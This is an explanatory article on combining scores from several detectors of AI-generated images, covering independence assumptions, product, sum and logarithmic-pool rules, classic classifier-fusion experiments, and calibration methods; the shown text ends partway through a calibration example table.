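# Combining the Probability Scores of Different Detectors, and What Correlated Failures Do to the Benefit

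## What a detector reports and what it means to combine several

A detector is a classifier that examines an input and reports how likely it is to belong to one target class, such as images made by a generative model, malicious network traffic or harmful messages. Every detector makes mistakes, but different detectors often make them on different inputs. Fusion merges the outputs of several detectors into one score or decision. Ross, in *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, defines it as reconciling evidence from multiple sources to reach a decision. Fusion is meant to reduce errors overall and to keep the system working when one member (a detector inside the fused system) gets an input wrong. Both benefits depend on how often the members fail together. If all of them miss the same fake, their scores contain little information that any merging rule could use to detect it.

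In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about combining the judgments of jurors by majority vote, assuming that each voter is right with the same probability p and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict 89.6% of the time. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury has one member. Engineers also had to combine fallible judgments in sensor fusion, where they merge readings from instruments such as radar and infrared cameras, and in biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. A technical report from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2015) dates the discussion of systems with several independent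 biometric measures to at least 1974.

Combining classifiers became a field of research within pattern recognition in the 1990s. Roli (2003), in *Fusion of Multiple Pattern Classifiers*, cites a 1990 result by Hansen and Salamon that applies Condorcet's theorem to classifiers, and warns that majority voting quickly loses its advantage when the classifiers depend on each other. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived many of the merging rules then in use from one probabilistic framework by varying the assumptions and approximations. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, later listed their comparison of those rules among the results that made up the field's conventional wisdom, although the comparison used a database of only 37 people.

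### Three detectors of AI-generated images

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built, deployed and then tested a fusion system called QUORUM, which they report on in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. They describe it as unremarkable, the kind of system a competent team builds, which makes it a useful running example. It combines three openly available detectors, each of which takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. QUORUM treats that number as the probability that the image is AI-generated. Singh and colleagues chose these detectors because they work on different kinds of evidence, hoping that their errors would differ too.

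The Swin classifier, named after its neural-network architecture, uses a picture's content to classify the whole picture as artificial or human. It learned to do this from labelled examples. Such a classifier can in principle pick up flaws that a person could also see, such as an implausible object or the anomalous shadows and vanishing points that *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) mentions. The Swin classifier is weak, and its makers call it a proof of concept for older generators and direct users to a newer detector.

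AIDE looks for frequency traces. Many generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full image, and the enlarging step can leave a faint periodic pattern that the eye does not notice. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into its spatial frequencies, turns the pattern into visible spikes, as *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) explains. AIDE selects the two flattest and the two busiest patches of 32 by 32 pixels and filters out the picture content, which leaves a noise-like residue to classify. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing weaken or remove these traces. The traces are also fainter in images from recent diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step, than in those from the older generative adversarial networks (GANs). AIDE comes in three versions with the same architecture and different training data, so QUORUM merges five scores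 from three detectors. Singh and colleagues state that they do not count these as five independent experts.

Nonescape passes the image through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without human labels, and classifies the features DINOv2 produces. Nonescape's developers left DINOv2 unchanged, so nothing in those features comes from training on fakes.

### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, an operator needs a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores above it. A miss is a fake that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a genuine image that scores above it. Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate is enough to judge a detector by itself, since a detector that flags everything never misses a fake. Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed algorithms for iris recognition, makes the same point in a technical report, where he notes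 that a system that rejects every candidate never accepts an impostor.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine images wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. It is 0.5 for random guessing and reaches 1 when every fake scores higher than every genuine image.

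AUC does not measure whether a given threshold is sensible. Singh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to classify 2,000 face images, half of them generated by a GAN called StyleGAN. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Score | AUC | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, ProGAN version | 0.996 | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Nonescape | 0.957 | 1.2% | 39.6% |
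| AIDE, GenImage version | 0.921 | 50.4% | 1.2% |
| AIDE, SD14 version | 0.882 | 46.0% | 4.9% |
| Swin classifier | 0.619 | 66.4% | 19.7% |

The GenImage version of AIDE ranks the faces well but misses half the fakes, because it gives most fakes low scores and real images even lower ones. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.059 raises its accuracy from 74% to 85%. Nonescape has the opposite problem, and its best threshold is 0.881. Singh and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same images they scored, so the gains are slightly overstated. A score of 0.5 means different things from these two detectors, so averaging their scores is a problem. The absolute numbers may also be unreliable, because the real and synthetic images in this collection went through different JPEG compression and can be told apart by the file header alone.

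A detector's scores are calibrated when, among all inputs scored p, a fraction p belongs to the target class. Calibration and AUC are separate properties. Halving every score leaves the ordering, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but if the detector was calibrated before, its scores are now half what they should be.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the inputs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of fakes and raises false alarms on 1% of genuine images. In a collection that is half fake, 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, only about 8% of its flags are correct, because there are far more genuine images for each fake and therefore more false alarms.

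The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6. A flag from this detector is 90 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine image (90% against 1%), so it adds ln 90, or 4.5, to the log-odds. A base rate of one in a thousand has log-odds of −6.9. One flag raises this to −2.4, a probability of 8%. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the image, the log-odds rise by another 4.5 to 2.1, a probability of 89%.

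That second addition is legitimate only under conditional independence: once the true class is known, one detector's output says nothing further about the other's. Kittler and colleagues write the assumption as a product, where x₁ to x_R are the measurements that R classifiers take and w is the true class:

p(x₁, …, x_R | w) = p(x₁ | w) × … × p(x_R | w)

The condition on the true class matters because two good detectors will usually agree simply by both responding to the truth, and that agreement does no harm. The harm comes from dependence within a class. If, among fakes, a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other more likely, the second flag or all-clear is weaker evidence than it counts for in the sum.

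### Features, scores or verdicts

*A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) distinguishes five points at which a system can merge information: raw sensor data, features, scores, ranked lists of candidates, and final decisions. Ranked lists are for picking one identity out of many, and merging raw data generally requires several sensors or samples. A system whose detectors all answer one question about the same image is therefore left with features, scores and decisions.

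Feature fusion joins the detectors' internal measurements and trains one classifier on all of them. It discards the least information, but it requires access to every detector's internals, and the measurements are not always easy to combine. *Multi-Feature Fusion Approach for Generative AI Images Detection* (2026) joins noise statistics and texture measures with the output of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and has to normalise them first so that the much longer CLIP vectors do not dominate. Zhou (2026), in *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection*, reports that existing detectors of this mixed type still lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar generators, and attributes this partly to a conflict between high-level semantic representations and low-level frequency patterns.

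Decision fusion needs only each detector's yes or no, so it works even with a commercial product that outputs nothing else. However, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same vote. Kittler and colleagues derive the majority vote by rounding each classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1 before adding them.

Score fusion sits between the two. Singh, Singh and Ross found that it is the most common kind in the biometric literature because commercial products usually expose their scores but not their features. It preserves how sure each detector was, but the scores must be put on a common scale, which Roli warns is not trivial when they differ in range or type. QUORUM works at this level. The hard questions about fusion arise here, such as how far one confident but mistaken detector can shift the result. That question barely comes up when every detector has exactly one vote.

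### The arithmetic of independent detectors

The benefit of independence is easiest to see with yes/no votes. Suppose three conditionally independent detectors each miss 10% of fakes and raise false alarms on 1% of genuine images. These error rates are close to those of the ProGAN version of AIDE on the StyleGAN faces.

Under the rule "flag if any flags", a fake gets through only when all three detectors miss it, with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. A genuine image avoids a false alarm only when all three pass it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, about 3%. Under a majority vote, a fake gets through when at least two detectors miss it, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, about 0.03%. The last two columns below show the results of these rates for a million images, of which a thousand are fake.

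| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 |
| Flag if any flags | 0.1% | 3.0% | 999 | 29,671 |
| Flag if at least two flag | 2.8% | 0.03% | 972 | 298 |
| Flag only if all flag | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 729 | 1 |

The majority vote misses fewer fakes and wrongly flags fewer photographs than the single detector. "Flag if any flags" nearly eliminates misses, but at this base rate only about 3% of its flags are correct, compared with 77% for the majority vote. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a missed fake is compared with a wrongly flagged photograph.

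Combining two tests can increase errors even when the tests are independent. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example with two identity tests. The weaker test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while both rates are 1 in 1,000 for the stronger test. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject, which is 5.5 times as many errors. Requiring people to pass both tests reverses the two counts, so the total is still 1,100. To benefit from combining the tests, the operator must first change the weaker test's threshold. Under the "either" rule, the weaker test's false-accept rate must be less than twice the stronger test's error rate.

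Condorcet's condition also applies here, separately within each class. The Swin classifier misses 66.4% of fakes at a threshold of 0.5. Three independent detectors with that miss rate would miss about 74% under a majority vote.

Merging scores avoids part of this problem, because the operator can choose a new threshold after the merge and compare systems at the same false-alarm rate. In large-scale NIST tests on biometric scores, fusing two fingerprints, or one fingerprint and a face, generally cut false rejects by 50 to 90% compared with the stronger input, with false accepts held constant. This is strong evidence for fusion under favourable conditions, since a finger and a face are physically separate sources of evidence, whereas all of QUORUM's detectors examine the same image file.

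Every figure in the table assumes conditional independence. Kittler and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unrealistic in many situations, but they argue that it holds in some applications and is a workable approximation in many others. They also point out that people who use the standard merging rules often rely on it without knowing. If three detectors instead erred on exactly the same images, every rule in the table would give a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the second and third detectors would contribute nothing.

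It is hard to guess from a description of the detectors where a real set will fall. AIDE, the frequency-based detector, also has a branch built on a CLIP-family model, so it shares some of its approach with Nonescape. And detectors that work on learned features rely less on meaning than researchers had often supposed. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) used a diffusion model to take real photographs part of the way towards noise and then regenerate them. The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, yet the detector's score moved closer to "fake" the more noise had been added. Swapping frequency bands between images showed that the cues the detector relied on lay mainly in the low-to-middle range.

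So a learned-feature detector may also be using frequency traces, though mostly in a different band from the fine detail that compression destroys. Cozzolino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which CLIP features were largely independent of low-level forensic traces, which is encouraging for pairing detectors like Nonescape and AIDE. But neither finding shows how often those two detectors miss the same fakes. Measuring that requires counting their errors on the same set of images.

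## Fixed rules for combining probabilities

A fixed rule combines the detectors' scores with a formula that needs no training. Suppose three calibrated detectors give an image scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for "AI-generated", and half of all the images they examine are AI-generated. Seven common rules combine these scores as follows.

| Rule | Fused score | What justifies it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
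| Product rule | Sum of the log-odds, less a correction for the base rate | Conditional independence and accurate scores | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic pool | Weighted mean of the log-odds | Overlapping evidence and calibrated scores | 0.81 |
| Linear pool | Weighted mean of the scores | Noisy estimates of one probability | 0.80 |
| Median | Middle score | As for the mean, with occasional wild scores | 0.80 |
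| Maximum | Highest score | An upper bound on the mean | 0.90 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | An upper bound on the product | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | Count of scores above the threshold | Independent members of equal accuracy | Flag, 3 to 0 |

The product rule gives 0.99 rather than 0.80 because it treats the three scores as separate pieces of evidence, while the averages treat them as three readings of the same piece.

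### Adding evidence with the product rule

The product rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let x₁ to x_n be the measurements that n detectors take from an image. The odds that the image is fake, given all of them, are

P(fake | x₁, …, x_n) / P(genuine | x₁, …, x_n) = [P(fake) / P(genuine)] × [p(x₁, …, x_n | fake) / p(x₁, …, x_n | genuine)]

Under conditional independence the last ratio splits into n separate ratios, one per detector, each giving how much likelier that detector's measurement is for a fake than for a genuine image. A detector does not report this ratio. It reports a probability, whose odds are the prior odds (the base rate expressed as odds) times the ratio. Dividing each detector's odds by the prior odds recovers the ratio, and substituting the results into the equation and taking logarithms gives

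fused log-odds = sum of the members' log-odds − (n − 1) × prior log-odds

Each of the n scores already includes the base rate, so their sum includes it n times. Subtracting it n − 1 times leaves it counted once.

At a base rate of 0.5, the prior log-odds are zero, so the correction disappears. The three scores have log-odds of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, which add up to 4.43, a probability of 0.99. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1.

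The correction matters a great deal at other base rates. Suppose a tenth of the images are fake and two independent detectors both score an image 0.3. Each detector has tripled the probability that the image is fake, so together they should raise it further, and the formula gives 62%. Averaging the scores would give only 30%. Adding the log-odds without the correction would give 16%, which is lower than either score.

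Under this rule, one classifier can also rule out a class by giving it a probability close to zero, as Kittler and colleagues point out. At a base rate of 0.5, two scores of 0.95 and one of 0.001 combine to 0.27, and a score of exactly zero makes the result zero whatever the other scores are.

### Averaging evidence with the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted mean of the log-odds, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, the result is the geometric mean of the odds. In the example, the pooled odds are the cube root of 84, or about 4.4, which gives a probability of 0.81.

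Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains how this pool differs from the product rule. Each member's log-odds are the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of that member's evidence. When the weights sum to 1, the pool adds the weighted average of these terms to the prior log-odds, while the product rule adds their sum.

Neyman uses a coin to show that either answer can be wrong. The coin's chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two forecasters have each seen one flip come up heads, and each correctly reports a 2/3 probability that tomorrow's flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3, and both the linear and the logarithmic pool give it. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 3/4, but both pools still give 2/3, which is too low.

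The product rule gives 4/5 in both cases. This is far too high when the forecasters saw the same flip, because the rule counts that flip twice. It is a little too high even when they saw different flips. Those flips are independent once the coin's bias is known, but knowing tomorrow's result, which the forecasters are predicting, would not reveal the bias. The flips are still related through the bias, so multiplying the forecasts counts some evidence twice.

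Detectors can share evidence in the same way. Three copies of a detector that scores an image 0.8 contain no more information than one copy. The logarithmic pool gives 0.8, but the product rule gives 0.98. QUORUM uses three different versions of AIDE, and the product rule would count any evidence they share three times. Averaging QUORUM's five scores with equal weights would avoid inflating the combined score, but would still give AIDE three-fifths of the weight.

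Other rules lie between these two. Neyman describes a generalised logarithmic pool in which the weights on the members' evidence can sum to any number. A total of 1 gives the ordinary pool, and a total of n, with a weight of 1 for each member, gives the product rule. He cites Satopää and colleagues, who found that a total of 2 did well on real-world forecasts. For the three detectors, a total of 2 would give 0.95. There is no reason to expect the same total to suit detectors, since the best total depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

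An operator who only needs a ranking can use either the product rule or the logarithmic pool. With equal weights, the product rule's log-odds are n times the logarithmic pool's, minus a constant, so both rules rank images in the same order and have the same AUC. Counting evidence twice distorts the probability, which causes harm when someone acts on the number itself, for example by removing every image with a fused score above 0.95.

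### The linear pool against the logarithmic pool

The linear pool and the logarithmic pool both average the scores, and for moderate scores they give nearly the same result, as with the 0.80 and 0.81. They differ much more when one score is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares them on forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, for which the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%.

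If both members are calibrated, 3% is the more sensible answer. A calibrated detector that scores an image 0.001 is wrong about such images one time in a thousand, so the score is very strong evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, a score of 0.5 is no evidence. In the linear pool, this uninformative score pulls the result most of the way back to the middle. Neyman reports that the logarithmic pool has typically done better than the linear pool on real-world data, which fits this argument, although the data are forecasts, not detector scores.

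The argument fails if the extreme score is a mistake. Suppose one member gives the true class a probability of two in a billion and the other gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives the true class about 0.00005, and the linear pool gives it 0.25. One of n equally weighted members can move the linear pool by at most 1/n, but its influence on the logarithmic pool has no limit. This difference matters most when someone has deliberately fooled that member.

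Neyman and Roughgarden prove a formal version of this weakness. They study an aggregator that learns the members' weights over many rounds, with a penalty in each round equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. If an adversary can choose both forecasts and outcomes freely, no method of learning weights for the logarithmic pool can guarantee that the aggregator's average penalty will approach that of the best fixed weights, because a single confident error can add a penalty too large for all later rounds to offset. When the members are calibrated, they give an algorithm that does have this guarantee. The case for the logarithmic pool therefore depends heavily on calibration, which raw detector scores often lack.

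The choice also depends on how much an operator values precision near 0 and 1. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden link each way of pooling forecasts to a way of grading them that rewards honest reporting. The quadratic score penalises the squared distance from the truth, so 0.01 and 0.001 earn almost the same grade. The logarithmic score treats them as very different. The linear pool matches the quadratic score and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic one, because each pool maximises the guaranteed improvement, under its matching score, over trusting a member picked at random. On a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, a probability of 0.001 is typical and 0.01 is suspicious, which favours the logarithmic score.

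When the base rate changes, the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the scores are adjusted before or after pooling, but the linear pool does not. Suppose two detectors are calibrated for a collection that is half fake, and an operator moves them to a platform where a tenth of the images are fake. Adjusting for the new base rate divides the odds implied by each score by nine. For an image with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the logarithmic pool gives 0.25 in either order, while the linear pool gives 0.30 if the scores are adjusted first and 0.21 if they are pooled first. Statisticians call the logarithmic pool's property external Bayesianality. With it, the operator doesn't have to choose an order, but it does not make the pooled score calibrated, and either pool may need recalibrating.

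### From the product to the sum

Kittler and colleagues arrive at the average by a different route, as an approximation to the product rule. They add a second assumption to conditional independence, that no classifier's output is far from the base rate. Each classifier's probability for class w is then P(w) × (1 + δ), where δ is small. The product rule multiplies these terms together, and when every δ is small, the products of two or more of them are negligible. Dropping those products leaves the sum rule:

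support for class w = sum of the classifiers' probabilities for w − (R − 1) × P(w)

R is the number of classifiers. The formula has the same shape as the product rule in log-odds, with probabilities in place of log-odds.

The approximation is excellent for weak evidence but fails for strong evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, scores of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.51 give 0.56 under both rules, but scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a support of 1.4 under the sum rule, which is not a probability. The sum rule can still pick a class, because it only needs to compare the support for each one. When the classes have equal base rates, the subtracted term is the same for all of them, so comparing sums is the same as comparing averages. The linear pool with equal weights therefore makes the same choices as the sum rule, even though the numbers differ.

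With two detectors and two classes, the average and the product also make the same choices. At equal base rates, the product rule picks "fake" when s₁ × s₂ is greater than (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂). Multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to s₁ + s₂ > 1, which is the condition for the average to exceed 0.5. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) prove this equivalence in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* and show that it holds in no other case. With three detectors, for example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.54, so the average picks "fake", but the product rule gives 0.14 and does not.

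Even with two detectors, the average and product rules are equivalent only for choosing the more likely class. The score pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7) both average 0.7, but the product rule gives 0.90 for the first and 0.84 for the second. An operator who sets a threshold other than 0.5 can therefore get different results from the two rules.

### Maximum, minimum, median and vote

The remaining rules are further simplifications. Kittler and colleagues get the minimum rule by replacing the product of the probabilities with its smallest factor, which is an upper bound on the product. They get the maximum rule by replacing the average with its largest term, which is an upper bound on the average. These bounds can be loose, so this derivation gives little reason to expect either rule to work well. The median rule replaces the average with the median because a single outlying score barely affects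 the median.

For detectors with one target class, the highest score exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one detector flags the image at that threshold, and the lowest score exceeds it exactly when all of them do. With an odd number of detectors, the median exceeds it exactly when a majority flags the image. For three independent detectors, these rules therefore have the same error rates as "flag if any flags", "flag only if all flag" and the majority vote in the earlier table.

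The mean can disagree with the median. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have a median of 0.6 and a mean of 0.43. Chen and Cheng, in *An asymptotic analysis of some expert fusion methods*, model the members' scores as draws from one distribution. They show that, as the number of members grows, the median and the vote give the same decision, but the mean can give the opposite one if the distribution is skewed.

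*A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles* (Kuncheva and Rodríguez, 2012) derives conditions under which majority voting minimises errors, starting from conditional independence and an assumption about the members' accuracies. In the simplest case, every member is right with the same probability p in both classes, so each vote raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount, ln(p/(1 − p)). At equal base rates, the sign of the total then depends only on which side has more votes. If the members' accuracies differed, their votes would need different weights.

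Alkoot and Kittler, in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, simulated how an unweighted vote and the sum perform when the classifiers differ in strength. They took pairs of classifiers whose true probabilities for the correct class had the same average, such as 0.7 and 0.7 or 0.5 and 0.9, and added random errors. The vote did worse with the unequal pair, in which the classifier at 0.5 is guessing but its vote counts as much as that of the classifier at 0.9. The sum did about equally well with both pairs, but this was close to inevitable, since the design held the average fixed, as they acknowledge.

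### The experiments of Kittler and colleagues

Kittler and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. In the first, three systems checked a person's claimed identity from a frontal photograph, a profile photograph and a voice recording. The researchers reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. In the second, four classifiers read handwritten digits from addresses on US mail. The classifiers used different descriptions of each digit, and were trained on 18,468 samples and tested on 2,213.

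| Method | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 1.95% |
| Median | 1.2% | 1.81% |
| Majority vote | – | 2.04% |
| Product | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 6.1% |

The sum rule came first on the identity test and a close second on digits. The identity result is weak evidence for ranking the best rules because the test set had only 37 genuine claims. One wrongly rejected person amounts to 2.7% of those claims, which is more than the gap between the sum and product rules. On digits, the error counts of the median, sum and vote rules differ by at most five images. The digit experiment does clearly show that the product rule failed, since it made more errors than any of the four classifiers alone.

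Kittler and colleagues trace the failure to zeros, since a single zero for the correct digit rules it out. One classifier, which matched the structure of each digit against stored prototypes, gave all ten digits a zero whenever it found no match. Confident mistakes also produced zeros. For one image of a 0, three classifiers gave the correct digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, and the fourth gave it 0.00. The average for the correct digit is 0.74, but the product is zero. The fourth classifier was the most accurate of the set, so even an accurate classifier can rule out the correct digit if it makes some of its mistakes with complete confidence. The sum rule corrected 66 of the 107 digits that this classifier misread.

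Conditional independence held better in the identity experiment than in the digit experiment. For the identity task, Kittler and colleagues computed correlations within each class and found that features from different sources were only weakly related, apart from a small set of profile measurements. They could not do this for the digits and wrote that they could only hope the assumption held roughly. Their error counts suggest that it did not. The sum rule misread 43 digits. For 30 of them, at least one of the four classifiers was right, so all four misread the other 13. If the classifiers had erred independently at their reported rates, all four would have been expected to misread only about 0.04 digits.

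### Why the rule with the strongest assumptions did best

Kittler and colleagues were surprised that the sum rule did so well, because its derivation needs every assumption behind the product rule and one more. The extra assumption was plainly false for the digits, where classifiers often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. They looked for an explanation in estimation error, the gap between a classifier's output and the true probability.

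Let P_i be the true probability that classifier i should report for some class, and let e_i be its error. To a first approximation, the errors multiply the class's support by these factors:

product rule: 1 + (e₁/P₁ + … + e_R/P_R)

sum rule: 1 + (e₁ + … + e_R) / (P₁ + … + P_R)

The product rule divides each error by its own probability, so a small error on a small probability has a large effect. The sum rule divides the total error by the total probability, which is usually greater than 1 for the most likely class, so the error shrinks. Suppose the true probabilities for "genuine" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every estimate is 0.05 too high. The support for "genuine" rises by about 92% under the product rule and by 25% under the sum rule. Hojjatoleslami (1997), in *Error sensitivity*, makes the same argument for a weighted average.

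So the sum rule has a larger approximation error than the product rule but is less affected by bad inputs, and it is more accurate overall when the inputs are bad enough. The analysis does not show how bad they have to be, because it never compares the two kinds of error directly. It also assumes small errors and probabilities above zero, so it does not strictly cover the zeros that ruined the product rule on digits. Kittler and colleagues offer the analysis as a plausible explanation, or at least part of one.

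Averaging can also work for a simpler reason. Kittler and colleagues distinguish classifiers that measure different things from classifiers that use the same measurements. Classifiers that use the same measurements all estimate one probability, so averaging their noisy estimates cancels some of the noise. Their errors must partly differ, but their evidence need not be independent. Many real sets of detectors fall between the two cases. For QUORUM, this reasoning suggests averaging the three AIDE scores first and only then asking whether to add their evidence to that of the other detectors.

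### When the product rule wins

The sum rule did not always do best in later experiments. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (Cicconet, 2013) cites work in which the product rule did better at recognising guitar chords from sound and video, and other work in which the sum rule did better at verifying identity from face and voice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed fifty years of research on combining forecasts and found that simple averages are hard to beat, but that studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is better. Most of that research concerns forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, so it is only loosely relevant to detector scores.

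Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) provide the most useful comparison for choosing a rule, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*. They took 2,000 digits from the maps of a Dutch utility company and described each digit in four ways. For each type of classifier, they trained one classifier per description and combined the four. The table gives some of their error rates, averaged over eight runs. "Unscaled" means that one of the four descriptions mixed features with very different ranges, which made the classifier trained on it worse.

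| Classifier type | Best single | Mean | Median | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian linear | 5.2% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Fisher linear | 7.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Karhunen-Loève linear, scaled | 4.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Karhunen-Loève linear, unscaled | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, scaled | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, unscaled | 2.8% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

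The product rule was best for all the linear classifiers, whose probabilities vary smoothly. A nearest-neighbour classifier scores a digit by its distance to the closest training examples, so its probabilities change more abruptly and include more outliers. The median was the safest choice for these classifiers. One poor classifier in the combination made both the mean and the product worse than the best single classifier, but did not change the median's result.

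The two unscaled rows also show that a classifier's own error rate is a poor predictor of how much it harms the combination. The poor nearest-neighbour classifier misread 24% of the digits, and the mean rule's error rate with it in the set was more than double the rate for the scaled set. The poor Karhunen-Loève classifier misread 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits, yet the combination that included it beat the best single classifier under all three rules. Van Breukelen and colleagues observe that Gaussian classifiers give probabilities close to the base rates when they cannot separate the classes, so bad ones have little influence. The Karhunen-Loève classifier computes its probabilities in the same way, which probably explains why it did so little harm.

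## Calibrating detectors and fitting the combination to data

The fixed rules use every score as it is. This is a mistake with QUORUM's detectors, because on the StyleGAN faces the best threshold was 0.881 for Nonescape and 0.059 for the GenImage version of AIDE. An operator with labelled examples can do better by converting each detector's scores into calibrated probabilities and by fitting the combination itself to the data.

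### Putting unlike scores on one scale

A calibration map takes a detector's raw score and returns the share of fakes among inputs with that score. The operator should fit it on labelled inputs the detector did not train on. Detectors usually separate fake from real better on their training examples than on new inputs, so a map fitted on the training examples would make the scores look more reliable than they are.

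Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities. When the raw score already lies between 0 and 1, a common variant works on the log-odds:

calibrated log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

A slope a below 1 corrects an overconfident detector by pulling its scores towards 0.5, and the intercept b shifts them all up or down. As a rough illustration, if a is 1 and b moves each detector's best threshold on the faces to 0.5, a Nonescape score of 0.95 becomes 0.72 and a GenImage AIDE score of 0.3 becomes 0.87. AIDE's score is the stronger evidence that the image is fake, even though only Nonescape's raw score is above 0.5.

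Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled examples by score, counts genuine as 0 and fake as 1, and merges neighbours whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average label. Suppose six images, from lowest score to highest, are genuine, genuine, fake, genuine, fake and fake. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns both their average, 0.5. The six calibrated values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This flexibility helps when the true curve is not S-shaped, but isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. The zeros and ones here come from having only six examples, and a single zero would ruin the product rule, as it did in the digit experiment of Kittler and colleagues.

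Neither method changes how well a single detector ranks images. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, prove that a calibration map that never decreases leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged, apart from ties. Calibration can still change the combined ranking, because that ranking depends on how the detectors' scores compare with each other.

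A calibrated probability also contains the base rate of the labelled set. As in the product rule, dividing out the prior odds leaves the strength of the evidence, called the likelihood ratio. To move a detector to a platform with a different base rate, the operator replaces one prior with the other:

new log-odds = calibrated log-odds − old prior log-odds + new prior log-odds

Suppose a score corresponds to a 95% probability that an image is fake, on a set where half the images are fake. The score's likelihood ratio is 19, so on a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, the same score corresponds to a probability of only 1.9%. This correction assumes that fake and genuine images each have the same distribution of scores on the platform as in the original set. If the fakes come from a new generator, this assumption probably fails, and the operator needs new labelled data.

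### Why an average of calibrated scores is not calibrated

Calibrating each detector does not calibrate their average. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too close to the middle.

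Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a small example, shown here for two detectors. The four pairs of scores are equally common.

| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Average | Actual share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

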